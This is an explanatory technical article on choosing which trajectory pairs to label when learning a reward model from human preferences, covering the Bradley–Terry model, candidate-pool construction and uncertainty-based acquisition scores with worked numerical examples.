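# Choosing which trajectory pairs to label on a small budget: uncertainty, diversity and random selection

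## How a reward model is learned from compared trajectories

Preference-based reward learning teaches a machine what people want by showing them two examples of its behaviour and asking which is better. A program uses the answers to fit a reward model, a function that gives any piece of behaviour a score. Reinforcement learning can then use that score as a reward, which a robot or language model learns to increase by trial and error. The method suits tasks whose goal people can recognise but cannot easily write as a formula, such as doing a clean backflip or giving a helpful reply.

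Human attention limits how many trajectory pairs can be labelled. A simulator or a language model can generate almost unlimited new behaviour, but a person needs seconds or minutes to make each comparison. A project soon has far more pairs than answers, so someone has to decide which pairs to show. This decision matters most when the budget or the annotator's patience allows only a few dozen or a few thousand answers.

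### One comparison, from clip to label

In the best-known example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind (2017) trained simulated robots without giving the learning program the true reward. One of the robots, Hopper, is a single leg that has to hop to the right. A trajectory is the simulator's record of what the robot observed and did at every step. For a language model, the trajectory is the response it wrote or the sequence of actions it took. Whole trajectories are tedious to judge, so Christiano and colleagues cut out short stretches called segments, which were 1.5 seconds long in the robotics tasks. Two segments shown together for comparison make a pair, which much of the literature calls a query.

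A contractor watched the two clips and picked the one in which "better things happen". For Hopper, contractors were told to judge first by movement to the right and to break near-ties by the height of the robot's centre. They pressed the left or right arrow key to choose a clip, up for a tie and down for "can't tell". The software stored each answer, called a preference label, as two weights, with 1 for the chosen clip and 0 for the other, or one half each for a tie. It discarded "can't tell" answers. The average comparison took three to five seconds.

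### From the label to an updated reward model

A label is a choice and a reward model produces numbers, so something has to connect them. Nearly everyone in the field uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write $R(A)$ for the total of the reward model's scores over the steps of segment $A$. The model takes the chance that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ to be the logistic function of the difference in totals:

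$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

If two trajectories have equal total predicted reward, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. As the gap between the totals grows, the probability approaches one for the trajectory with the higher total and zero for the other. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to give the odds of a win.

Training then looks for the reward model under which the recorded answers were most probable. The quantity it minimises is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled pairs, where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the stored weights of the label:

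$$L = -\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) - \mu_B \log P(B \succ A)$$

Suppose the current reward model gives clip $A$ a total of 1.2 and clip $B$ a total of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that the contractor picks $A$ is $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$, or 0.69. If she picks $A$, the loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$. If she picks $B$, it is $-\log 0.31 = 1.17$. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference has size 0.31 if she picks $A$ and 0.69 if she picks $B$, so the less likely answer has more than twice the effect on the model. If she picks $B$ and the difference is reduced by half the slope, it falls from 0.8 to about 0.46, and the predicted chance of $A$ falls from 0.69 to 0.61. A tie would also bring the two totals closer together, but by a smaller amount.

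In a real system, the step changes the weights of a neural network, which shifts the two totals and those of every other clip the network represents similarly. This is how a few hundred labels can shape a score for millions of moments of behaviour. It is also why a second label on a nearly identical pair adds little new information.

Comparisons can identify only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Totals of 101.2 and 100.4, for example, would give the same 0.69. In the simplest case they describe, the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, and learning it amounts to ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two members' features. A feature with the same value in both members contributes nothing to that regression, however much people care about it.

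The Bradley–Terry model assumes that annotators' mistakes vanish as the gap in quality between two trajectories grows, but real annotators sometimes press the wrong key on an easy pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the 0.69 above to 0.67 and caps predictions at 0.95. *Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026), a robotics paper, also asks annotators to compare two trajectories, but argues that the standard formula ignores the annotator's attention. It adds weights, set separately for each question, for how strongly each feature influences the answer. The unmodified Bradley–Terry formula is still the usual starting point.

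### The labelling loop

One label changes little, so the procedure runs in rounds. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a generic version, and most published systems vary it only in detail:

1. The current policy, meaning the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, produces trajectories.
2. Software cuts them into segments where necessary and forms candidate pairs. The unlabelled candidates are the pool.
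3. A selection rule picks pairs from the pool, usually by giving each one an acquisition score and taking the highest. Random selection draws them uniformly instead.
4. Annotators label the selected pairs.
5. The reward model trains again on all the labels collected so far.
6. Where the project also trains a policy, the policy learns from the new scores, and its changed behaviour supplies the next trajectories.

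The rounds end when the budget, the number of labels the project can buy, has run out.

A batch is the set of pairs sent to the annotators together before the reward model retrains. With a batch of one, the computer can use all earlier answers to choose each question, but *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) points out that the person must wait while it does so. Simulated-control experiments often use larger batches, such as the 50 preferences at a time in *Residual Reward Models* (2025). Christiano and colleagues avoided the wait differently, by running acting, labelling and retraining in parallel, with each process passing its results to the next.

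Some projects leave out the last step and work from a fixed pool. In *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026) use preferences to learn what a controller should minimise in the small optimisation problem it solves to choose each move. Their selection rule took one pair at a time from a pool of 280 pairs, which came from ten existing controllers. A fixed pool is riskier when a policy keeps learning from the reward model, because the policy reaches situations that no labelled clip covers. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start of training on the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same rally endlessly.

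### Few bits, many pairs

A choice between two clips has two possible outcomes, so it conveys at most one bit of information, however long the clips are. *APReL* (2021), which presents a software library for this kind of learning, gives the example of comparing a car that speeds up at an intersection with one that slows down. If the reward model already predicts the answer with 95 per cent confidence, and that confidence is justified, the expected information is below 0.3 bits. Adding a tie option raises the maximum to about 1.6 bits, which is reached only if annotators choose all three answers equally often.

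As *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) sets out, $N$ trajectories allow $N(N-1)/2$ different pairs. A hundred trajectories make 4,950 pairs and a thousand make 499,500, which would take an annotator about 555 hours to label at four seconds each. Not every pair needs a label, but even sorting a hundred trajectories from worst to best takes at least 525 yes-or-no answers from a person who never errs, if the sorting can't rely on similarities between trajectories. Small budgets work only because the reward model generalises, and how well it generalises depends on which pairs it is trained on.

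How much a label improves the reward model depends on the source of the uncertainty about that pair. Suppose all the labels so far are for clips of Hopper upright, and the next pair compares a somersault with a slide along the floor. Several reward models could fit the existing labels equally well and still disagree completely about this pair. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, and a few labels on such clips would remove it. Now suppose the robot hops to the right at almost the same speed and height in both clips. An annotator might well prefer one clip on Monday and the other on Tuesday. This randomness in the answer is aleatoric uncertainty, and labels on other pairs will not remove it.

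The two can look exactly alike from outside. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating how unsure a reward model is, gives the standard way to separate them:

$$I(Y;\theta) = H(Y) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[H(Y \mid \theta)\right]$$

Here $Y$ is the answer not yet given, $\theta$ is the unknown parameters of the reward model, and $H$ is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. The left-hand side is the epistemic part, which is also the information the answer is expected to give about the reward. The last term is the aleatoric part. Suppose two reward models are equally plausible. On the somersault pair, one predicts 0.95 and the other 0.05. The average is 0.5, so the answer is as unpredictable as a coin toss, with an entropy of 1 bit. Under either model alone, only 0.29 bits would remain as noise, so the label is expected to give 0.71 bits of information about the reward.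 On the pair of matching hops, both models predict 0.5. The entropy is again 1 bit, but all of it is noise under either model, so the label is expected to give no information about the reward.

*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) computed epistemic uncertainty exactly for image classification. Selecting images by epistemic uncertainty took 47.8 per cent fewer labels to reach the same middling accuracy than selecting them by total uncertainty. It is harder to say how much the distinction matters in practice for preferences, because no one has exact values for a human annotator's preferences and a selection rule must rely on estimates.

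### What a small budget has meant

The smallest budgets are used on simple tasks. *PB$^2$* (2025) uses 4 to 20 queries in two-dimensional navigation and a maze. El Hasnaouy and colleagues trained their controller with 40 labels, 20 to start with and 20 chosen using their selection rule, and it did about as well as one learned from 300 labels.

Studies in simulated robotics usually use hundreds to a few thousand labels. *PAWS* (2026) reports results with 50 and 500 preferences on walking robots. It also collected 50 comparisons from each of ten people for each of two robot-arm tasks. The labelling schedule in *Residual Reward Models* totals 500 labels for a two-legged walker and 1,000 for a four-legged one. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) uses 2,000 pairs in one of its settings, but only 100 human-labelled pairs for a task in which a robot hand manipulates a pen. Christiano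 and colleagues used 700 human labels for most of their robotics tasks, 900 for a backflip and 5,500 for each Atari game.

Scripts produced many of these labels. A script that reads the true reward labeled the 2,000 pairs just mentioned, and El Hasnaouy and colleagues used a rule that prefers the trajectory that settles sooner. People get tired and lose interest, while a script usually makes only the mistakes the experimenter builds in. On most robotics tasks in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, human feedback ranged from half as efficient as scripted feedback to equally efficient, so a number of labels that was enough with a script may be too small for a project with human annotators.

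Reward models for language models are usually trained on thousands of comparisons or more, probably in part because the models are larger. Liu and colleagues list the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open model from Meta, as having an internal representation of 4,096 numbers, from which the reward model computes its score. Even the simplest reward model has a weight for each of these numbers, and a few hundred bits of information from labels cannot determine that many weights.

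Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 of their labels took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. At that price, a project may do better to pay for labels on more randomly chosen pairs than to build a selection rule. Careful selection is easier to justify when the judge is a specialist or when each comparison requires reading two long answers.

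### Which pairs should get the labels?

The question of which pairs to label is nearly as old as preference-based reinforcement learning, which Kaufmann and colleagues trace to two 2011 papers, one by Akrour and co-authors and one by Cheng and co-authors. In 2012 Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, defined a trajectory preference query as a pair of short runs from the same starting state, shown to an expert who picks the one closer to the desired behaviour. They inferred a policy directly, without a reward model, and their expert was a program that was given a good policy and answered with some noise. They compared random queries with two active rules. One rule chose a query when two policies, both plausible given the answers so far, behaved differently enough from the same starting state. The other searched a set of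 candidate queries for the one likely to change the learner's probabilities over policies most, and took roughly ten times as much computation.

On Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, random selection needed more than 500 queries to match 50 chosen by the rule that requires more computation. Many different policies produce almost the same motion on this task, so random queries tended to show pairs that were hard to tell apart, and later queries increasingly resembled earlier ones. The rule had almost no advantage on two other tasks. Random selection needed only 25 queries to learn to swing up a two-link robot called Acrobot, which left little room for improvement. In bicycle balancing, the experimenters started every query with the bicycle close to upright, where good and bad riding are easy to distinguish, so even random pairs were informative.

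A scarce label could go to the pair whose answer the model predicts with the least certainty, because a predictable answer adds little information. It could also go to a pair unlike those already chosen, because ten uncertain pairs may all involve the same uncertainty. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) describes the aim of active learning as finding the most "informative or diverse" questions, which seems to treat either property as sufficient. A third option is to choose a pair at random, which takes almost no computation and doesn't depend on the model's uncertainty estimates, which are based on very few labels at the start. Christiano and colleagues found that choosing by uncertainty made results worse on some tasks, so random selection is the baseline that any other rule has to beat with the same number of labels.

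## Building the pool of candidate pairs

A selection rule can only choose pairs that are already in the pool, so the pool limits how diverse the labelled pairs can be. If every trajectory shows Hopper standing up, no acquisition score can select a pair that would help the reward model learn about falling. Even a very large pool can lack diversity. Ten trajectories of 1,000 steps each contain 9,510 different 50-step segments, which make about 45 million pairs. But at most 200 of those segments fit without overlapping, and all of them come from ten runs that may be very similar.

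### From policies to pairs

The current policy is usually the easiest source of trajectories, because it is producing them anyway. A project can also use earlier versions of the policy, several policies trained side by side, or existing controllers. It can also change how the current policy behaves. RUNE, the method in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trains several reward models on the same labels and gives the policy a bonus for going where their predictions disagree. The policy then visits situations whose reward is uncertain, which adds them to the pool before any pairs are selected.

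The next choice is how old the trajectories may be. Many simulated-control systems store past experience in a replay buffer and keep training the policy on it. Pairs from the buffer need no extra simulation, but the older ones show behaviour that the agent no longer produces.

Segment length also affects how useful a label is for training the reward model. A very short clip of a robot arm reaching for a drawer may end before the drawer opens. A long clip takes more time to watch and makes it harder to train the reward model to identify which steps led to the preference. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used 50-step segments for simulated robots. They then cut each labelled pair into 20 pairs of shorter snippets, 35 to 45 steps long, and gave every snippet pair the original label. This helped on most tasks, though a snippet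 can leave out the moment that determined the annotator's choice.

The last step is to decide which segments to pair. El Hasnaouy and colleagues only pair trajectories that begin in the same state. Their controller has to bring three masses, connected by springs, to rest. A run that starts at rest would be preferred to any run that starts with the masses displaced, however well the second was controlled, so the label would not show which controller is better. Two replies to the same prompt are matched in the same way. Matching matters less when the reward model scores individual steps, as it does for most walking robots, because a preference for a clip of an upright robot over a clip of a fallen one still teaches the model that being upright is good.

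### Query–policy misalignment

Hu and colleagues wanted to explain why elaborate selection rules often did little better than random selection. They describe a problem they call query–policy misalignment, in which the labelled pairs show behaviour that the current policy rarely produces, so the labels contribute little to its next improvement. Suppose a robot is learning to pick up blocks, and the reward model is most uncertain about clips in which the robot might hurt someone. Labels on those clips improve the reward model overall, but the robot still can't grasp a block.

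The first demonstration used an agent that had to cross a flat square from one point to another, with only eight labels on pairs of five-step segments. The agent learned with PEBBLE, a widely used system that draws pairs from the replay buffer. Whether PEBBLE chose pairs at random or by disagreement between reward models, most segments came from places the current policy no longer visited. The agent learned much better when the pairs came from its latest trajectories. On three simulated walking and running tasks, the current policy was also unlikely to take the actions shown in the segments PEBBLE selected.

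To fix this, they shrink the pool to the most recent trajectories, usually ten compared with PEBBLE's 100, and draw pairs from it at random. They also use hybrid replay, which takes half of the policy's training experience from those recent trajectories and half from the whole replay buffer. The policy therefore trains more on behaviour for which the reward model has fresh labels.

A short error bound supports the idea. Let $\epsilon$ be the average error of the learned reward over the states and actions that the current policy visits. Let $\alpha$ be the average error, over the same states and actions, in estimating the long-run value that the learned reward implies. The estimate then differs from the true value by at most

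$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

on average, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, as in the experiments, an average reward error of 0.01 can add as much as 1 to the error in value. Reward errors in places the policy never visits don't enter the bound at all. However, the bound is only about judging the current policy. To improve, the policy has to try actions it does not yet take, and the reward model may be badly wrong about those.

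The table gives results for PEBBLE with disagreement-based selection and for the full method of Hu and colleagues, both using the same number of scripted labels. The figures are means and standard deviations over five runs. The last column is for an agent trained on the true reward.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | Recent pool and hybrid replay | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 60 | 205 ± 103 | 672 ± 129 | 949 |
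| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 803 ± 133 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 653 ± 109 | 812 |
| Quadruped, running | 600 | 167 ± 149 | 404 ± 100 | 660 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 670 ± 302 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 467 ± 32 | 503 |
| Opening a door (% success) | 3,000 | 79.6 ± 39.8 | 84.4 ± 14.5 | 100 |

The gains are large for the walker and the running quadruped. For the door, the difference is small compared with the spread between runs. The full method also includes the snippets described above, so the table can't show how much the pool contributed. Two other tests measure the pool's effect more directly. Adding only the smaller pool to PEBBLE clearly improved its results on the walker and cheetah tasks, and taking 20 or 50 per cent of the pairs from the whole replay buffer made the full method worse. With 100 labels from two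 people, the full method also learned faster than PEBBLE on the cheetah task.

A pool can be too small. Hu and colleagues tried pools of 5, 10 and 50 trajectories and generally recommend 10. They suspect that two segments from a very small pool are too likely to resemble each other. For the manipulation tasks, they used 30 or 60 trajectories.

### The case for broad coverage

Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, argue that relying on the current policy for candidate pairs creates blind spots. A policy that follows the current reward model produces trajectories that grow more and more alike. If some very different behaviour would be better, no pair includes it, so no label can correct the model. The agent can then get stuck with behaviour that beats small variations on itself but is far from the best.

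One method trains a population of policies. The first maximises only the learned reward. Each of the others also receives a bonus for visiting states from which a classifier can identify the policy, but only while its predicted return is above a set fraction of the first policy's. Annotators then compare segments from different policies. These segments are easier to tell apart, but all score reasonably well under the current reward model.

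Using several policies is not enough without the bonus. Driss and colleagues tested a version in which each policy followed its own reward model, all trained on the same labels. The reward models were so similar that the population did about as well as the single-policy method of Hu and colleagues. A script produced all the labels in these experiments and gave inconsistent answers when two trajectories had similar returns.

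The two groups disagree less than it seems. Hu and colleagues found that labeling old trajectories was wasteful, but also that their agent did worse without the part of its training objective that encourages varied actions. Old trajectories often differ from current ones because they are worse, whereas the population in *PB²* adds variety from competent policies, which seems a better use of a small budget. Work on language models has made similar compromises. *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning* (2024) describes some methods that query the current model's own responses and others that add an exploratory policy to cover more of the space.

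### Choosing exploratory trajectories before any feedback

*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) proves that a pool built entirely in advance can be enough if it covers the right differences between trajectories. The pool therefore doesn't always have to grow with the policy, although the endless Pong rallies in Christiano and colleagues' experiment might suggest that it does.

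The proof needs strong assumptions. The true reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and annotators must answer according to the Bradley–Terry model. The agent must also be able to learn accurately how its environment responds to actions, without seeing any reward. The method then works as follows:

1. The agent explores and learns a model of the environment.
2. For any policy $\pi$, the model predicts the average features $\phi(\pi)$ of its trajectories.
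3. The algorithm looks for the two policies whose difference in features, $v = \phi(\pi_0) - \phi(\pi_1)$, is least covered by the pairs chosen so far. It measures this by $\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$, where the matrix $\Sigma$ records the differences already covered.
4. It adds $vv^\top$ to $\Sigma$ and repeats the search until it has one pair of policies for every label in the budget.
5. Each pair of policies runs in the real environment and produces one pair of trajectories. Only then do people label them.

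Suppose there are two features, speed and height, and $\Sigma$ starts as the identity matrix. One pair of policies differs by 3 in speed only, so it scores 3. Another differs by 2 in height only, so it scores 2. The algorithm takes the speed pair first, which raises the entry for speed in $\Sigma$ from 1 to 10 and lowers that pair's score to $3/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.95. The height pair still scores 2, so it comes next. The algorithm doesn't use a reward model, so the same pool can be used to learn many different rewards, and several annotators can work through it in parallel without waiting for a computer.

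The guarantee is that, with high probability, the final policy comes within a chosen error $\epsilon$ of the best policy available. Leaving out trajectory length, the size limits on features and weights, and logarithmic factors, the number of labels it needs grows as

$$\frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of features. Halving the permitted error quadruples the labels, and so does doubling the number of features. The number of states in the environment does not appear, whereas an earlier guarantee by Pacchiano and co-authors requires more labels as the number of states grows. Zhan and colleagues shift that cost to exploration, which needs no people.

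The theorem's weak point is $\kappa$, which measures how flat the logistic curve becomes when one trajectory is far better than the other. On the flat part, annotators nearly always give the same answer, so their answers give little information about how much better the preferred trajectory is. If the largest possible total reward of a trajectory rises from 1 to 5, $\kappa$ grows from about 5 to about 150, and the label requirement grows nearly 900-fold. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how many labels to buy, but its third step is useful for finding gaps in a pool.

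### Pools from a learned dynamics model

A learned model of the environment can also produce the trajectories, so a robot need not carry out every behaviour that people judge. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) get their pool from the planning their robot already does to choose actions. The planner samples many action sequences and predicts where each one leads. It keeps those with the highest predicted reward, samples new sequences close to them, and repeats this several times.

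By the last iteration, the surviving trajectories look so alike that people would struggle to compare them. The pool therefore combines some of the best trajectories from the last iteration with some that the planner rejected in each earlier one. All of them start from the robot's current state, so their starting states match automatically. The system saves them at one random moment in each episode, so that starting states vary across episodes. It then picks the pairs whose labels are expected to give the most information about the reward.

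With 60 labels in a simple maze, the robot reached the goal in all 16 test runs after 30 training runs, while PEBBLE needed 200. However, Liu, Datta and colleagues had already used 1,000 trajectories to learn the dynamics, against 150 for PEBBLE's initial exploration, so the advantage depends on reusing the dynamics model for other users or tasks. Their method also did better than PEBBLE with 80 labels on a simulated task where a robot scratches a person's itch. The labels came from a script that made no mistakes and skipped close calls. The experiments compared the whole system with PEBBLE and did not test a pool taken only from the last iteration.

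Sometimes an agent can't explore at all. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) give the example of intensive care, where trying out treatments could kill patients. One option is to draw pairs from recorded trajectories. Pace and colleagues instead use the records to learn a dynamics model, then ask for preferences between simulated trajectories. They generate these using optimistic estimates of reward, to learn about policies that might be best, but the final policy avoids relying on situations that the records cover poorly.

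In Pace and colleagues' analysis of recorded pairs, the bound on the final policy's shortfall has two terms. One shrinks as people label more pairs, but the other depends on how well the records cover what the best policy would do, and no number of labels reduces it. They also conclude that labels are most useful when they narrow down which policies could be best, rather than when they give as much information as possible about the reward everywhere. This agrees with the diagnosis of Hu and colleagues.

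### Making new pairs to order

Query synthesis constructs each pair when it is needed instead of choosing from a fixed pool. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* describes a version that uses a standard numerical optimiser to search for the two trajectories whose comparison would give the most information about the reward. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) argues that pool-based selection takes a lot of computation because it needs a large set of unlabelled candidates. Its method, Info-Synth, can use an ideal pair directly when the options vary continuously, as shades of blue do. For text summaries, it has to choose from a set of allowable pairs, because an ideal point between two summaries is not itself a readable text.

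El Hasnaouy and colleagues tried synthesizing new pairs as well as selecting them from their pool. In each round, their program picks a starting state far from all those already used. It runs two controllers from that state: the latest one learned and one drawn at random from a collection of older ones. The judge compares the two runs, and the program retrains the controller and adds the new version to the collection. After 20 rounds, the controller took 9.55 steps on average to settle the masses, compared with 8.86 for one learned from 300 labels. The scripted judge preferred it from 98 of 200 starting states.

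El Hasnaouy and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure can get stuck. The starting states keep changing, but nothing makes the controller try new behaviour. If the latest controller beats all the older ones, each answer confirms what the reward model already predicts, even if there is a much better way to control the masses. A fixed pool at least contains behaviour that does not depend on the current model's mistakes.

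In every round, for both synthesis and pool-based selection, the experimenters trained two versions of the controller and kept the one with the shorter worst settling time. A human judge would need at least one more comparison per round to choose between the versions, adding at least 20 to the 40 labels the experimenters counted.

### What to inspect before spending a label

Duplicates are the easiest problem to find. Software can flag segments that overlap in time and measure the distance between the rest to find repeated behaviour. Keeping only one segment from each group shrinks the pool, but its size then better reflects how many distinct segments it contains.

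Missing behaviours are harder to spot, because a behaviour that doesn't appear in a few random clips may just be rare. If a behaviour makes up one per cent of the segments, there is a 55 per cent chance that 30 random pairs won't include it, and it takes about 150 pairs to bring that chance below 5 per cent. It is quicker to list the successes and failures that the reward model must tell apart and search for each one with a simple measurement, such as the height of Hopper's body or whether the drawer moved. If one is missing, it has to be produced with another policy, added noise or a different starting state. The list should include what the current policy does now, since a pool of old failures can look varied but be of little help.

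The last check is whether the two trajectories in each pair start in comparable states. If the annotator will judge how well the agent coped, a pair in which one robot starts upright and the other on its back should be replaced with two attempts from the same position.

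## Scoring pairs by the model's uncertainty

The usual way to rank the pairs in a pool is by how uncertain the reward model is about which trajectory the annotator will prefer, since a predictable answer adds little information. For example, a reward model that has learned to favour an upright Hopper can already predict that the annotator will prefer a hop to a fall. If it gives the hop a 99 per cent chance of being preferred, and that figure is right, the answer conveys only 0.08 bits on average. Random selection still spends part of the budget on such pairs, and that part grows as the reward model improves because more answers become predictable.

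Suppose four-fifths of a pool consists of such pairs, while labels on the remaining fifth give an average of 0.26 bits of information each about the reward. Random selection then averages at most 0.12 bits per label. A rule that picked only from the informative fifth would average more than twice as much, at least until its labels began to give overlapping information.

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, turn this argument into a guarantee. They measure a pair's uncertainty by $\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$, the score that Zhan and colleagues use to find gaps in a pool, where $v$ is now the difference between the two responses' features. When this uncertainty is small, the method skips the label and leaves the policy unchanged. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of labels grows no faster than $d^2/\Delta^2$, where $d$ is the number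 of features and $\Delta$ is the gap in reward between the best response and the next best. Labeling every prompt would require a number of labels that grows with the number of prompts.

### The formulas and what they cost

Most scores need an ensemble, which is a set of $M$ reward models trained on the same labels from different random starting weights. Let $p_m$ be model $m$'s predicted probability that the annotator prefers $A$ to $B$, and let $\bar p$ be the average of these predictions.

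The simplest score is the entropy of the average prediction:

$$H(\bar p) = -\bar p \log_2 \bar p - (1-\bar p)\log_2(1-\bar p)$$

The entropy of the mean prediction, $H(\bar p)$, reaches its maximum of 1 bit when $\bar p$ is 0.5. It also takes the least compute, because it needs only one reward model. Some systems use a different quantity with a similar name, the average of the ensemble members' own entropies, $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$.

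Ensemble variance measures how far the members' predictions lie from their average:

$$V = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m - \bar p)^2$$

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes this kind of disagreement as the most common uncertainty-based score. Computing it requires training $M$ models and usually retraining them after every batch. Some systems instead use the variance of the predicted reward difference, which can rank pairs differently. If one model predicts a difference of 4 and another predicts 8, they disagree widely about the reward, but they predict the same label with probabilities 0.98 and 0.9997, so one label would hardly help to tell which model is right.

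A third score is the length of the ensemble's prediction interval. In its simplest form, this is the largest $p_m$ minus the smallest. *RewardUQ* gives a version that starts from each trajectory's reward. The upper bound $\overline r$ is the ensemble's mean reward plus $\beta$ standard deviations, and the lower bound $\underline r$ is the mean minus the same amount. With $\sigma$ for the logistic function, the length is

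$$\sigma\big(\overline r(A) - \underline r(B)\big) - \sigma\big(\underline r(A) - \overline r(B)\big)$$

Mutual information is the epistemic part of the uncertainty, as defined earlier for the general case. With an ensemble, the estimate is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average of the members' entropies:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

This takes no more training than computing the variance does. Scoring also takes little compute, because each model evaluates trajectories rather than pairs. For a thousand trajectories, five models need 5,000 evaluations, and simple arithmetic then gives the scores of all 499,500 pairs. Obtaining models that represent the remaining uncertainty well takes more compute. Zhou and Biyik avoid training separate networks by sampling reward models from a small subspace of one network's weights.

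Volume removal treats learning as the elimination of possible reward functions. Each answer reduces the weight of the functions that gave it a low probability. If the annotator picks $A$, a share $\bar p$ of the total weight remains and $1-\bar p$ is gone. Picking $B$ removes $\bar p$. The expected removal is therefore

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) + (1-\bar p)\bar p = 2\bar p(1-\bar p)$$

Kaufmann and colleagues describe a version that uses the smaller of the two removals, $\min(\bar p, 1-\bar p)$. Both versions depend only on the average prediction and are highest when it is 0.5. Volume removal takes about as much computation as mutual information and has a serious flaw, since it gives the highest possible score to a pair of identical trajectories.

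### Three pairs and five reward models

Suppose an ensemble has five members. For pair X, all five predict 0.5. For pair Y, they predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. For pair Z, four predict 0.01 and one predicts 0.5.

| Score | Pair X | Pair Y | Pair Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average prediction (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Average of the members' entropies (bits) | 1 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Ensemble variance | 0 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
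| Largest minus smallest prediction | 0 | 0.8 | 0.49 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Expected volume removal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.19 |

Entropy and volume removal give X and Y the same score, although only Y's label would help decide between the five models. The average of the members' entropies is worse, because it ranks X first. Variance, interval length and mutual information all score X at zero.

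Z's variance is less than half of Y's, but its mutual information is almost as high. If the annotator gives the answer to which four models assign a probability near zero, that answer is strong evidence for the fifth model. A difference between probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5 therefore matters more than the variance indicates.

*RewardUQ* sets bounds on each trajectory's reward separately, so its interval can overstate how much the models disagree about a pair. Suppose each of the five models gives both clips in pair X the same reward, but that reward is −2 in one model and −1, 0, 1 and 2 in the others. All five still predict a preference probability of 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, however, the bounds on that probability are 0.04 and 0.96, so the interval is 0.92 long. If each model gives the two clips in pair Y rewards of equal size and opposite sign, that pair's interval is only 0.68 long, and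 the rule would wrongly choose pair X, on which the models agree.

This can happen because comparisons identify only differences in reward, so the basic training loss doesn't keep the members on the same scale. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's two rewards towards zero. Computing the interval directly from the predictions $p_m$ also avoids the problem.

### Pairs that are merely hard to judge

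When two trajectories are almost equally good, an accurate reward model predicts a probability near one half, so an entropy rule gives the pair a high score. The two matching hops described earlier would have nearly the maximum entropy after ten labels or ten thousand, so the rule would keep selecting such pairs for labeling even when the reward model could learn nothing more from them.

Labelers are also likely to take longer on these pairs and to answer "tie" or "can't tell" more often. Mutual information gives these pairs lower scores because it subtracts the randomness that each model predicts in the answer. According to *APReL*, questions chosen by mutual information are both informative and easy to answer.

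Kaufmann and colleagues say that the average of the members' entropies may be unsuitable for learning from people, because it measures noise in the answer. They also report that it often did better than random selection in experiments. Scripted labels may explain some of that success, because a script that reads the true reward can always pick the better of two nearly equal clips, while a person would be guessing.

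*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses the average of the members' entropies to exclude pairs instead of selecting them. Its system trains a language model and drops any pair whose average is above 0.6, using natural logarithms. Pair X, at 0.69, would be dropped, while pair Y, at 0.51, would stay. The filter needs members that already make meaningful predictions, because a new ensemble that predicts about 0.5 for every pair would lose the informative pairs along with the ambiguous ones.

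### The cold-start problem

With only twenty labels, the reward model is poor, and so are its uncertainty estimates. This cold-start problem matters most on a small budget, where the early labels are a large part of the total.

All the models can agree and still be wrong. Suppose that in each of the first twenty labelled pairs of Hopper clips, the faster robot also happened to be the taller one. All five models might learn to reward height. Shown a tall robot standing still and a lower one moving quickly, they might all predict 0.9 for the one standing still. The variance and the mutual information would both be zero, so the rule would pass over this pair, while random selection could still choose it and obtain a label that could correct the mistake.

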